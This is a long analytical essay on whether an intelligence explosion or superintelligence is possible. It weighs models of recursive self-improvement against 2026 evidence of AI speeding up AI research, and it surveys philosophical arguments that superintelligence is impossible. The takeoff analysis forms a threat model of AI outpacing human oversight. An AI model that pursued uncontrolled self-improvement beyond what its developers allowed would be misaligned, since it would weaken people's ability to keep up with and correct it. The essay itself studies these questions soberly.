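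With r = 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, so even infinitely many doublings would take only about 41 months in total. With r = 1, growth is exponential, which corresponds to constant recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so growth is linear. Benthall got the same result by making recalcitrance rise with intelligence.

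An explosion requires only that r stay above 1. Bostrom made a much stronger assumption, that recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles. Even a constant research effort would then keep doubling intelligence at regular intervals forever, which no finite value of r allows.

Progress can still be very fast for a year or so when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson give an example in which r is 0.7 and software efficiency is already doubling in a month when AI takes over the research. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout, but software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in less than a year. Fast progress just after automation would therefore not prove that an explosion had begun.

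### What would bring the series to an end

Nothing physical can double infinitely many times in 41 months, so r would have to fall at some point. On fixed hardware, any task requires some minimum amount of computation. Once the software got close to that minimum, further research would achieve almost nothing, and r would be near zero.

New hardware would allow further gains, but it has limits too. Engineers can push only so much energy through a circuit before it overheats. Thorstad adds that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, and that quantum effects become a problem as transistors shrink further. New chip factories also cost billions of dollars and take time to build.

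Benthall considered prediction part of any intelligent task, and he asked how much a machine could improve at it just by modifying itself. His imagined machine starts with some expectations and updates them as data come in. It could calculate the updates more accurately until they were exact, and faster up to the limit of its hardware. But it could not intelligently choose better starting expectations without looking at data, and it would have to observe the world to get new data. Benthall concluded that a machine could not set off an intelligence explosion merely by rewriting its own algorithms.

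Benthall's conclusion follows if the machine is cut off from new data and hardware. But an AI company's research systems could run experiments and train new models on the results, and the company would keep buying chips. Benthall also doesn't estimate how far present systems are from perfect accuracy or from the best use of their hardware. A limit a thousand times beyond today's performance would hardly help people keep up. In the r = 2 example, the thousandfold gain comes only about a month before the series ends.

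Nobody knows where the limits are. Eth and Davidson expect a good deal of room above human level, partly because a growing child's brain probably does far less computation than a company will use to train its first fully automated researcher, which would mean that much more efficient learning is possible. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* treats the distance to the limits as one of three numbers that determine the outcome, along with r and the initial speed-up from automation. One reader objected that many of the paper's inputs were little better than guesses, and worried that the formal presentation would make them look more solid.

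### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The fish that are easiest to catch go first, and each later one takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet growth in crop yields slowed by 15%. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them.

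He is probably right about that, but r already accounts for it. Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the r = 2 example, each doubling needs 41% more research than the last, but progress still accelerates because the research force doubles each time.

Computer chips, another of Thorstad's examples, show how much difference this makes. From 1971 to 2014, manufacturers had to increase their research effort eighteen-fold to keep up Moore's law, a doubling of transistors per chip about every two years. Thorstad uses this against Bostrom, who had assumed that roughly constant effort would sustain such a trend. Thorstad is right that effort was not constant, but it doubled only a little over four times in those 43 years, while the transistor count doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of transistors. That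 fits Eth and Davidson's figures of 5 to 7 for hardware and is far above the threshold of 1.

AI software is harder to measure. Eth and Davidson draw on Epoch AI's comparison of efficiency gains with the number of researchers in each field. The central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Other estimates ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle. Because these figures leave out new abilities and improvements made after training, Eth and Davidson raised their best guess to between 1 and 4.

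Ho and Whitfill also found central estimates above 1, but their ranges were wide and included values below 1. They don't trust the data much. They estimated effort in language modelling by counting papers on language, which can bias the estimate because it leaves out effort that spills over from other fields. The Transformer, the design behind most language models, borrowed one of its main components from research on images. They also had only an average rate for software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

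### Would research run out of computing power?

A process can go only as fast as its slowest part allows. If engineers eliminated nine-tenths of a program's running time but could not speed up the rest, the program would run only ten times faster. Thorstad expects self-improving AI to hit such a bottleneck.

The most likely obstacle is a shortage of computing power for experiments. AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and they made their past progress while their supply of computers was growing very fast. A million automated researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

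Ho and Whitfill estimated how much this could matter. They assumed that extra researchers can partly make up for a shortage of computers, and that a 1% increase in computing power raises research output by about two-thirds of 1%. They based the two-thirds figure on how AI companies divide their research budgets between computers and staff. If the number of computers is fixed, only a third of the feedback remains, so r must be divided by three, which puts all their estimates of it below 1.

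They based one of these estimates on OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. Their inputs give an r of about 0.96 before the correction and 0.32 after it. At 0.32, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last. They also considered a harsher possibility, in which research can't keep growing without more computers, no matter how many researchers there are. The loop would then die out whatever the value of r.

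Eth and Davidson gave several replies to the compute objection. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers might find bugs before a run starts and stop failed runs sooner. Some improvements, such as better tools for a finished model, need little computing power. Even so, Eth and Davidson lowered their best guess for r to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware.

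The time it takes to train each new model is another possible bottleneck, since a large training run can last for months. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers would use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, they could finish the next run in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to improve the model. They expect training time to delay an explosion but not prevent it.

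Under Ho and Whitfill's correction, an explosion would require r to be above 3 before adjusting for fixed hardware. Eth and Davidson's first range of 1 to 4 includes such values, but most of it is lower. The two sides disagree mainly about how well researchers can substitute for computers. Past data can't resolve this because the number of computers has never stayed constant. It probably wouldn't stay constant after automation either, which makes an explosion more likely than these calculations imply.

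### What the evidence from 2026 can show about r

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, though people still direct them. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. These figures come from ratings by the company's own models. If those ratings are sound, the figures are good evidence that automation is advancing quickly. But they measure who leads the work, not how much progress it produces, so r could still be 0.5 even if Claude led all of Anthropic's research.

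More direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main finding was that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the speed-up, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

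Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a May review, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's internal survey on the use of its models revealed little about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

A rival explanation is that the speedup came from training models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies started this kind of training. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist observed that this first acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and that progress at Anthropic sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. Anthropic may have benefited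 from reasoning training later. If so, the doubling in speed is a one-off gain from a new technique and is little evidence that AI is improving AI.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concluded from METR's findings that better models produce much more research labour than he had thought. He learned less about whether extra labour is useful when computers are scarce. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed although the growth of its training compute did not accelerate, which counts against the most extreme view of compute as a bottleneck. But the company's supply of computers was still growing, so nobody has tested what happens when the supply is fixed. Davidson took the report as moderate evidence for an explosion but thought it "could still go either way".

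Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it compounds depends on r, and an early doubling in speed isn't enough to tell. While AI is taking over tasks from people, progress can speed up even if r is below 1, because automation is enlarging the research workforce. That source of growth ends once AI has taken over all the tasks.

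Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The lab's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This is evidence that a company can automate most of its programming without doing research much faster. It doesn't show that r is low, because working out r from a steady trend also requires knowing how fast the lab's total research effort was growing and how much of the progress came from additional chips.

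In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements could be accurate if the effect became large only in the newest models. But his remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and it gives no value for r.

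*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, records how well the company's models predict unseen text after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measure, called pretraining loss. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next, averaged over the text. A lower loss means better prediction.

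In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct continuation rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

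Several things could have caused this besides AI speeding up research. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and was catching up. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord was concerned that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI had only a small amount of unseen text to test on.

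Pretraining loss also misses a large part of what makes a model capable. It doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems by trial and feedback (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Conversely, OpenAI's loss broke from its earlier trend in 2026 while two broader measures of capability did not, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish news report on a METR research note.

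Even if the acceleration is real, we can't estimate r from the record. OpenAI plotted loss against time, and Raschka wanted the same chart plotted against training compute. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from better software and how much from bigger training runs. Estimating r would require that breakdown and a measure of the research effort that went into the software.

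Ho and Whitfill think experiments would do more to settle the matter than further analysis of old data. One could randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and measure how much each group improves the software. One could also test whether methods discovered in small training runs still work in large ones. The second experiment needs enough computing power to train a leading model, so only a few companies could run it.

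## Could superintelligence be impossible?

Estimates of how fast machines would surpass people assume that someone can build a machine that matches human abilities. Some critics say they can prove this is impossible. Others accept that machines will match people at many tasks, but doubt that "smarter than humans" describes anything a machine could be.

### Gödel's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, precise enough for a machine to follow. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that if such a system is consistent (free of contradictions) and strong enough for basic arithmetic, there are truths about numbers that it cannot prove. He showed how to construct, for each such system, a statement G that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". A system that proved G would contradict itself, so a consistent system cannot prove G, which means G is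 true.

In 1959 the philosopher John Lucas used this result to argue that minds are not machines. A computer that proves theorems works as a formal system, so there is some G that it cannot prove. A human mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true. Lucas concluded that no machine can fully match a human mathematician. Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and suggested that conscious understanding depends on a quantum process that no computer can reproduce.

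Most scholars reject the argument. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can prove this too. To assert G outright, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. People have good reason to believe this of simple systems, but a system that reproduced everything a mathematician can do would be so complicated that nobody could be sure it was consistent. Mathematicians also make mistakes, so a formal system that exactly matched a mathematician's reasoning might well be inconsistent.

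Penrose's proposal also needs new physics. Fox (2024) explains in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that a quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and that an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps exponentially more slowly. So if quantum mechanics as we know it applies to everything, an ordinary computer could eventually compute anything a brain can. Even if Penrose were right about the brain, engineers might build a machine that used the same process, which Bostrom's definition would allow.

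The mathematical results AI systems produced in 2026 do not refute Lucas, because any theorem a machine proves is by definition provable in some formal system. But they make his point less important in practice. Even if there is a G that machines cannot prove, they have now solved problems that human mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### Can anyone model a mind?

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith (2026) accept that the mind is entirely physical but argue that no machine will ever have general intelligence. They start from the fact that computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. They call the brain a complex system, meaning roughly that its parts all affect one another, it constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, and it never settles into a fixed set of possible states. They say that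 mathematics can describe such systems only in part, and that without an adequate model of the mind, no amount of computing will reproduce it.

The central technical idea in their argument is the ergodic process, in which following a single case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They take a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler's wealth rises by 50% or falls by 40% on each toss of a fair coin. Averaged over many gamblers, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together leave a gambler with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original sum, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, gamblers who started with $100 have more than $13,000 on average, while the typical gambler has about 50 cents.

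Landgrebe and Smith think past data are a poor guide to human behaviour because it, too, is non-ergodic. The usual guarantees in machine learning hold only if the data a system receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. People and their circumstances keep changing, so a system that did well in training may do badly later.

This is a good reason to distrust guarantees, but a system can work without one, as people do. Landgrebe and Smith themselves write that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. So at least one physical system, the brain, copes with a changing world without a complete mathematical model of it, and Landgrebe and Smith don't show that a machine would need one.

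The sociologist Steve Fuller had raised a similar objection to Bostrom, expecting machines that imitate human methods to fail on genuinely new problems. Bostrom replied in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously* (2003) that a machine modelled on the brain could use every method people use, along with any others that someone discovered. His reply assumes that engineers can copy the relevant workings of the brain, which Landgrebe and Smith deny. They point out that an exact physical simulation would require knowing the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles. But a machine doesn't have to copy a particular brain particle by particle to solve the problems that brains solve.

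Landgrebe and Smith are more convincing when they criticise attempts to prove that human-level AI must be achievable. One attempt relies on a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. Another relies on the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. Even if that is true, someone still has to supply the right equations and starting conditions.

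They also argue that test scores exaggerate what AI can do. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of programming. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Leading models could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Memorised answers raise a model's score, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct programs, which lowers it. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that bad tests don't prove their thesis.

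Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests built from fresh material will show machines failing on anything absent from their training data. This has already proved wrong in mathematics. The AI model Fable helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing open problem in algebra, so the answer can't have been in its training data. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao judged that brute force was very unlikely to have found it. Such results don't address another of Landgrebe and Smith's claims, that people rely on unconscious practical skills for which no training data could exist.

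### The proof that learning is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, van Rooij and colleagues grant that the mind is a kind of computation and ask whether anyone could find the right program by learning from examples. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including those not yet invented.

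Ingenia's goal is deliberately modest. Suppose a situation has 100 possible responses, 10 of which a person might give. Random guessing would produce a human-like response 10% of the time. Ingenia's program has to beat that rate only slightly, but the margin must not shrink too quickly as situations become more complex. The learning method is also allowed to fail on most attempts.

The proof connects this task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver sees samples of strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and must decide whether some short program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown that this puzzle is intractable, assuming that a large class of hard problems has no fast solution. Nearly all experts believe that assumption, but nobody has proved it.

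Now suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could give it the samples from the puzzle, treating the strings as situations and the labels as human behaviour, and then test the resulting program on fresh samples. If the program beat guessing, a good short program must exist, and if none did after many attempts, there probably isn't one. The method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, which is supposed to be impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast method for learning human-like behaviour can exist.

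But the labels in the puzzle need not have anything to do with human behaviour. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that the proof assumes a method that can learn from any data a computer could efficiently generate. The proof shows that no fast method can do this, which computer scientists already knew in general terms. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, which has a great deal of structure. For example, people playing chess nearly always make legal moves. A method could exploit that structure and still fail on the strings in the puzzle.

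Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning would rule out things that computers already do. If "human behaviour" is replaced with "the correct label for a photograph", the proof would show that no fast method can learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, but a neural network learned to do this in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

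Someone might try to repair the proof by finding human behaviour that is unlearnable. People can carry out complicated procedures with pen and paper, such as encrypting a message with a secret key. No machine could learn to predict the encrypted message without the key, but neither could another person, so the machine's failure would hardly count as falling short of human level. Guerzhoy does not claim that a repair is impossible, or that human behaviour must be learnable. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable.

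*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, a later paper by Guerzhoy (2026), adds an argument from evolution. If no physical process could feasibly produce beings that use language as people do, then our existence would be an extraordinary fluke, unless those hard problems have fast solutions. He finds it easier to doubt the assumption about hard problems than to believe in the fluke. This argument is weaker than his first reply. As Bostrom warned, only planets where the fluke happened have anyone on them to ask the question. Evolution also did not work by learning from samples of human behaviour, so its success is little evidence of whether Ingenia's task is feasible.

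Even a repaired proof would apply only to machines that behave like people. A superintelligence has to outperform people, which is a different goal. The best chess programs do not imitate human players well, and a company can train a system by rewarding correct answers, whether or not a person would have given them.

No AI result from 2026 could refute the theorem, which concerns how the resources needed for learning grow as situations become more complex. But van Rooij and colleagues also drew the practical conclusion that AI systems would remain "off by light-years" however much they improved. That conclusion is still debatable as a claim about how closely machines resemble people, but it now looks wrong as a prediction of how capable they would become.

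### Is "smarter than humans" meaningful?

A less ambitious objection is that the concept of superintelligence is confused. In his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence is a mixture of many abilities and has no single scale. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Nobody can put a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla in order of intelligence. He therefore calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase.

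Kelly adds that human minds are not general either. They evolved to survive on this planet and represent a small part of a huge range of possible minds. The AI researcher François Chollet also argued in 2017 that no mind is truly general. On this view, engineers will build many kinds of machine intelligence, each better than people in some ways and worse in others. Kelly compares them to the machines of the industrial revolution. Together, those machines can run faster, lift more and cut better than any person, but no single machine beats an average person at everything.

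Kelly is probably right that there is no single scale of intelligence, but Bostrom's definition doesn't need one, because one can compare a machine with the best people one field at a time. Two athletes may be impossible to rank if one runs faster and the other jumps higher. But if one of them does both better, that athlete ranks higher no matter how much weight each event gets.

Kelly also predicts that no machine will ever be better all round. His comparison with industrial machinery is weaker for software, because programs are much easier to combine than physical machines. For example, a language model can call a chess program to choose a move. If the combined system works well enough as a unit, it could count as a superintelligence even though no part of it is good at everything.

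Kelly also argues that people think with their whole bodies, including the nerves in the gut, so only a machine made of something like human tissue could think much as people do. This may be true, but a superintelligence does not have to think as people do. In his reply to critics, Bostrom answered a related objection, that cameras and robotic limbs could never give a machine rich enough experience. He wrote that people with severe sensory or motor disabilities still develop normal intelligence, often with much less information than a computer could receive. This is good evidence that a mind needs little input, though all of those people started with a human brain.

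### The free-lunch argument

On his blog, The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that no mind could be better at everything. He starts from the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, which show that if an algorithm does better than average on one class of problems, it must do worse on another, when every possible problem counts equally.

Suppose a program has to guess the next digit in a string that begins 0, 1, 0, 1. Most people would guess 0, but half of all possible strings that begin this way continue with 1. Guessing 0 is better than guessing 1 only if regular patterns are more common than irregular ones, as they are in our world.

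Hoel recognises this limit and relies on a looser principle drawn from evolution. No organism could be the fittest in every environment, because it would have to withstand more heat than bacteria at deep-sea vents, survive more than a tardigrade can, and hunt better than a pack of orcas. He thinks minds face the same kind of trade-off, so improving a brain or a neural network for one purpose makes it worse for another, and a generalist would lose to specialists in each field.

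A reader's comment below the essay answers this well by pointing out that the theorems do not stop people from being better than lizards at a huge range of problems. Trade-offs become unavoidable only for a mind that is already as good as its resources allow, and humans may be a long way from that point. The reader adds that software can reorganise itself for the task at hand, while a brain mostly has to work with the structure it has.

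A longer reply, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, looks at the limits on human brains, many of which come from biology. A bigger brain uses more energy, gives off more heat, and has to fit through the birth canal. Neurons in the cortex couldn't be much smaller without misfiring at random. Evolution also selected people for having children and getting along in groups, which sometimes rewards being likeable over being right. A computer in a data centre has none of these constraints, although it has its own limits on energy and heat.

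Most mental abilities tend to go together in people. If strong trade-offs between abilities were unavoidable, we would instead expect people who are good at one kind of thinking to be bad at others. This correlation counts against Hoel's principle within the human range, but it doesn't show how far a machine could go before trade-offs became severe.

Hoel is right that nothing can be the best possible at everything, but a superintelligence only has to be much better than people. It could lose to a specialised chess program and still beat every grandmaster. Hoel has partly changed his mind since 2017. In a later note he says individual AI systems now do well across many tasks, and that he expects to see AI equivalent to humans in his lifetime, though he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible. By 2026 a single model could write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation, so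 the claim that generalists always lose to specialists looks much weaker. His claim about superintelligence remains untested, because nobody has yet built a machine that is far better than people at practically everything.

### Faster dogs and the human level

Some sceptics accept superhuman AI but reject the idea that it would arrive through runaway growth. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) expected machines to surpass people in 30 or 40 years without such growth. Adapting Vinge's example of a dog with a speeded-up mind, he argued, among other things, that faster chips alone will not make a machine more intelligent, just as thinking faster will not enable a dog to play chess.

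This is a fair warning to anyone who treats computing speed as intelligence. Bostrom denied doing so, and wrote in his reply to critics that his figure for the brain's processing power only estimated the hardware a human-level machine would need. The dog example is also less relevant once a machine can do what a good scientist does, because speeding up that machine would give speed superintelligence even if it never had an idea that a human couldn't have.

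Walsh also objects to treating the human level as a special threshold. Copernicus showed that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe, and Darwin showed that people are close relatives of apes, so Walsh argues that we should be wary of assuming that progress takes off just when machines reach our level. He is right that nothing about human intelligence guarantees a takeoff, but if our level is not special, progress is also unlikely to stop there.

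He also argues that doing a task well is different from improving one's own ability to learn. In 2016 he pointed out that neural networks had become much better at recognising speech without contributing anything to the design of neural networks. That evidence is now out of date, since AI systems do a growing share of AI research. It is still uncertain whether they can keep speeding up that research, partly because of diminishing returns.

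Walsh adds that some problems are too hard for any computer, however fast, and that others have no general method of solution. People face the same limits. A machine could fail at all of these problems and still be far better than people at the rest.

The programmer Maciej Ceglowski, a sceptic who called superintelligence "the idea that eats smart people", began his talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), by setting out six premises behind Bostrom's fears. Three are familiar from Bostrom's own case: thinking minds exist, the brain follows ordinary physics, and computers can still become much faster. The others are that no law of nature caps intelligence at the human level, that a machine mind would work and change at the speed of electronics, and that it would want to improve itself.

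Penrose rejects the premise about ordinary physics, at least if that means the physics we have now. Kelly doubts there is much room above the human level, and asks why people couldn't already be at the maximum. Ceglowski answers that someone who met a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought nothing could go faster. Evolution could never have produced a motorcycle directly, but it produced people, who built one. He thinks intelligence probably has some limit, but that nobody knows whether the smartest possible mind is twice as smart as people or sixty thousand times as smart.

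The premises about speed and self-improvement matter more for a sudden takeoff. Ceglowski said he had needed years of childhood, school and ordinary life before he could give his talk, and that a machine would have to redesign itself without similar experience. Current systems already avoid much of this delay, since training takes months and copies need no further training. A company can also set a machine to work on AI research whether or not the machine wants to improve itself.

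### An argument from our own existence

One last argument does not depend on facts about computers or brains. In *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, Pereira (2017) asks us to reason as if our present experience were a random sample from all the conscious experience there will ever be. If superintelligent machines eventually account for 99.9% of that experience, the chance of finding oneself human is at most one in a thousand. We find ourselves human, so Pereira concludes that such machines probably never become common, and that we are less likely to build any. The argument is weakest in how it counts experience. Other animals greatly outnumber people, so a simple count of conscious beings would already make it surprising to be human. To avoid this, Pereira gives larger minds more weight, but there is no agreed way to measure the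 size of a mind, and he has no independent evidence that people outweigh all other animals. The argument also works only if the machines are conscious, which Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not require. New AI results cannot settle either point, and Pereira says that his argument identifies no particular obstacle to building a superintelligence.

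## How close are machines now, and how good have forecasts been?

Nobody has shown that superintelligence is impossible, but it could be one year away or a hundred. As of December 2026, no public AI model meets Bostrom's definition, which covers practically every field. The best models beat most experts in a few fields, and some forecasters think machines may outperform people in nearly every field before 2028.

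### Field by field

Models are strongest where a computer can check the answer. They have settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) also reports that a system diagnosed simulated cases more accurately than generalist physicians.

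Models now do well on questions that need expert knowledge, too. Humanity's Last Exam tests reasoning across many academic disciplines. Phan and colleagues introduced it in a January 2025 paper of the same name and reported a best score of 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2%. The comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because the exam's makers had kept the first scores low by removing questions that the models of the time could answer, and because Claude Fable 5.2 could use tools.

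FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test from the company Cognition, uses a more practical standard, which is whether the people who maintain a piece of software would accept the AI's change. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's comparison, at 49.1%. Maintainers also turn down plenty of human work, so the score doesn't prove that the model is worse than a typical programmer. But a company that let the model change important software without review would be taking a large risk.

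Bostrom's definition also mentions social skills. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuasion is only one social skill, though, and a good canvasser may be bad at others, such as running a team.

General wisdom is the hardest part of the definition to test, and the results so far are poor. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for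 models a year earlier.

None of these tests involves physical work. A machine could meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence without hands, but it would need them to replace surgeons or electricians, and many forecasts are about when machines will be able to do every human job.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Many recent forecasts rely on a measure called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, had AI models attempt the same tasks, and worked out how each model's chance of success fell as the tasks got longer.

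The usual curve has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and b is how steeply performance drops. When t equals h, the chance is one in two. Suppose b is 1 and the horizon is 27 hours. The model would then succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person a little under seven hours and 90% of three-hour tasks. For 99% success, the tasks could be only about 16 minutes long. The hours measure how difficult a task is for people, and the model itself may finish much sooner.

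In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were growing roughly tenfold a year, doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months.

METR needed new tasks because models could already do nearly all the old ones. Most tasks behind the original measurements took people eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter of 2025–26, describes even an expanded set as nearly saturated. This made the estimates very rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Longer tasks help, but timing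 two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of expert work.

Two reanalyses suggest how reliable these numbers are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. This matters less for forecasts, because at the current rate horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months.

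The other reanalysis poses a bigger problem for extending the trend. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to check whether difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It mostly does, but tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Nobody knows yet whether there is another easy stretch, or a hard one, between tasks that take a week and tasks that take a year.

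### Why real work goes worse than the tests

Test tasks have clear instructions and a way to tell whether the answer is right, but much real work has neither. A researcher choosing what to study next may not find out for years whether the choice was good. Training is also weakest on this kind of work, because reinforcement learning needs a way to score each attempt. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not extend to work that is harder to check.

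OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) examines how AI agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

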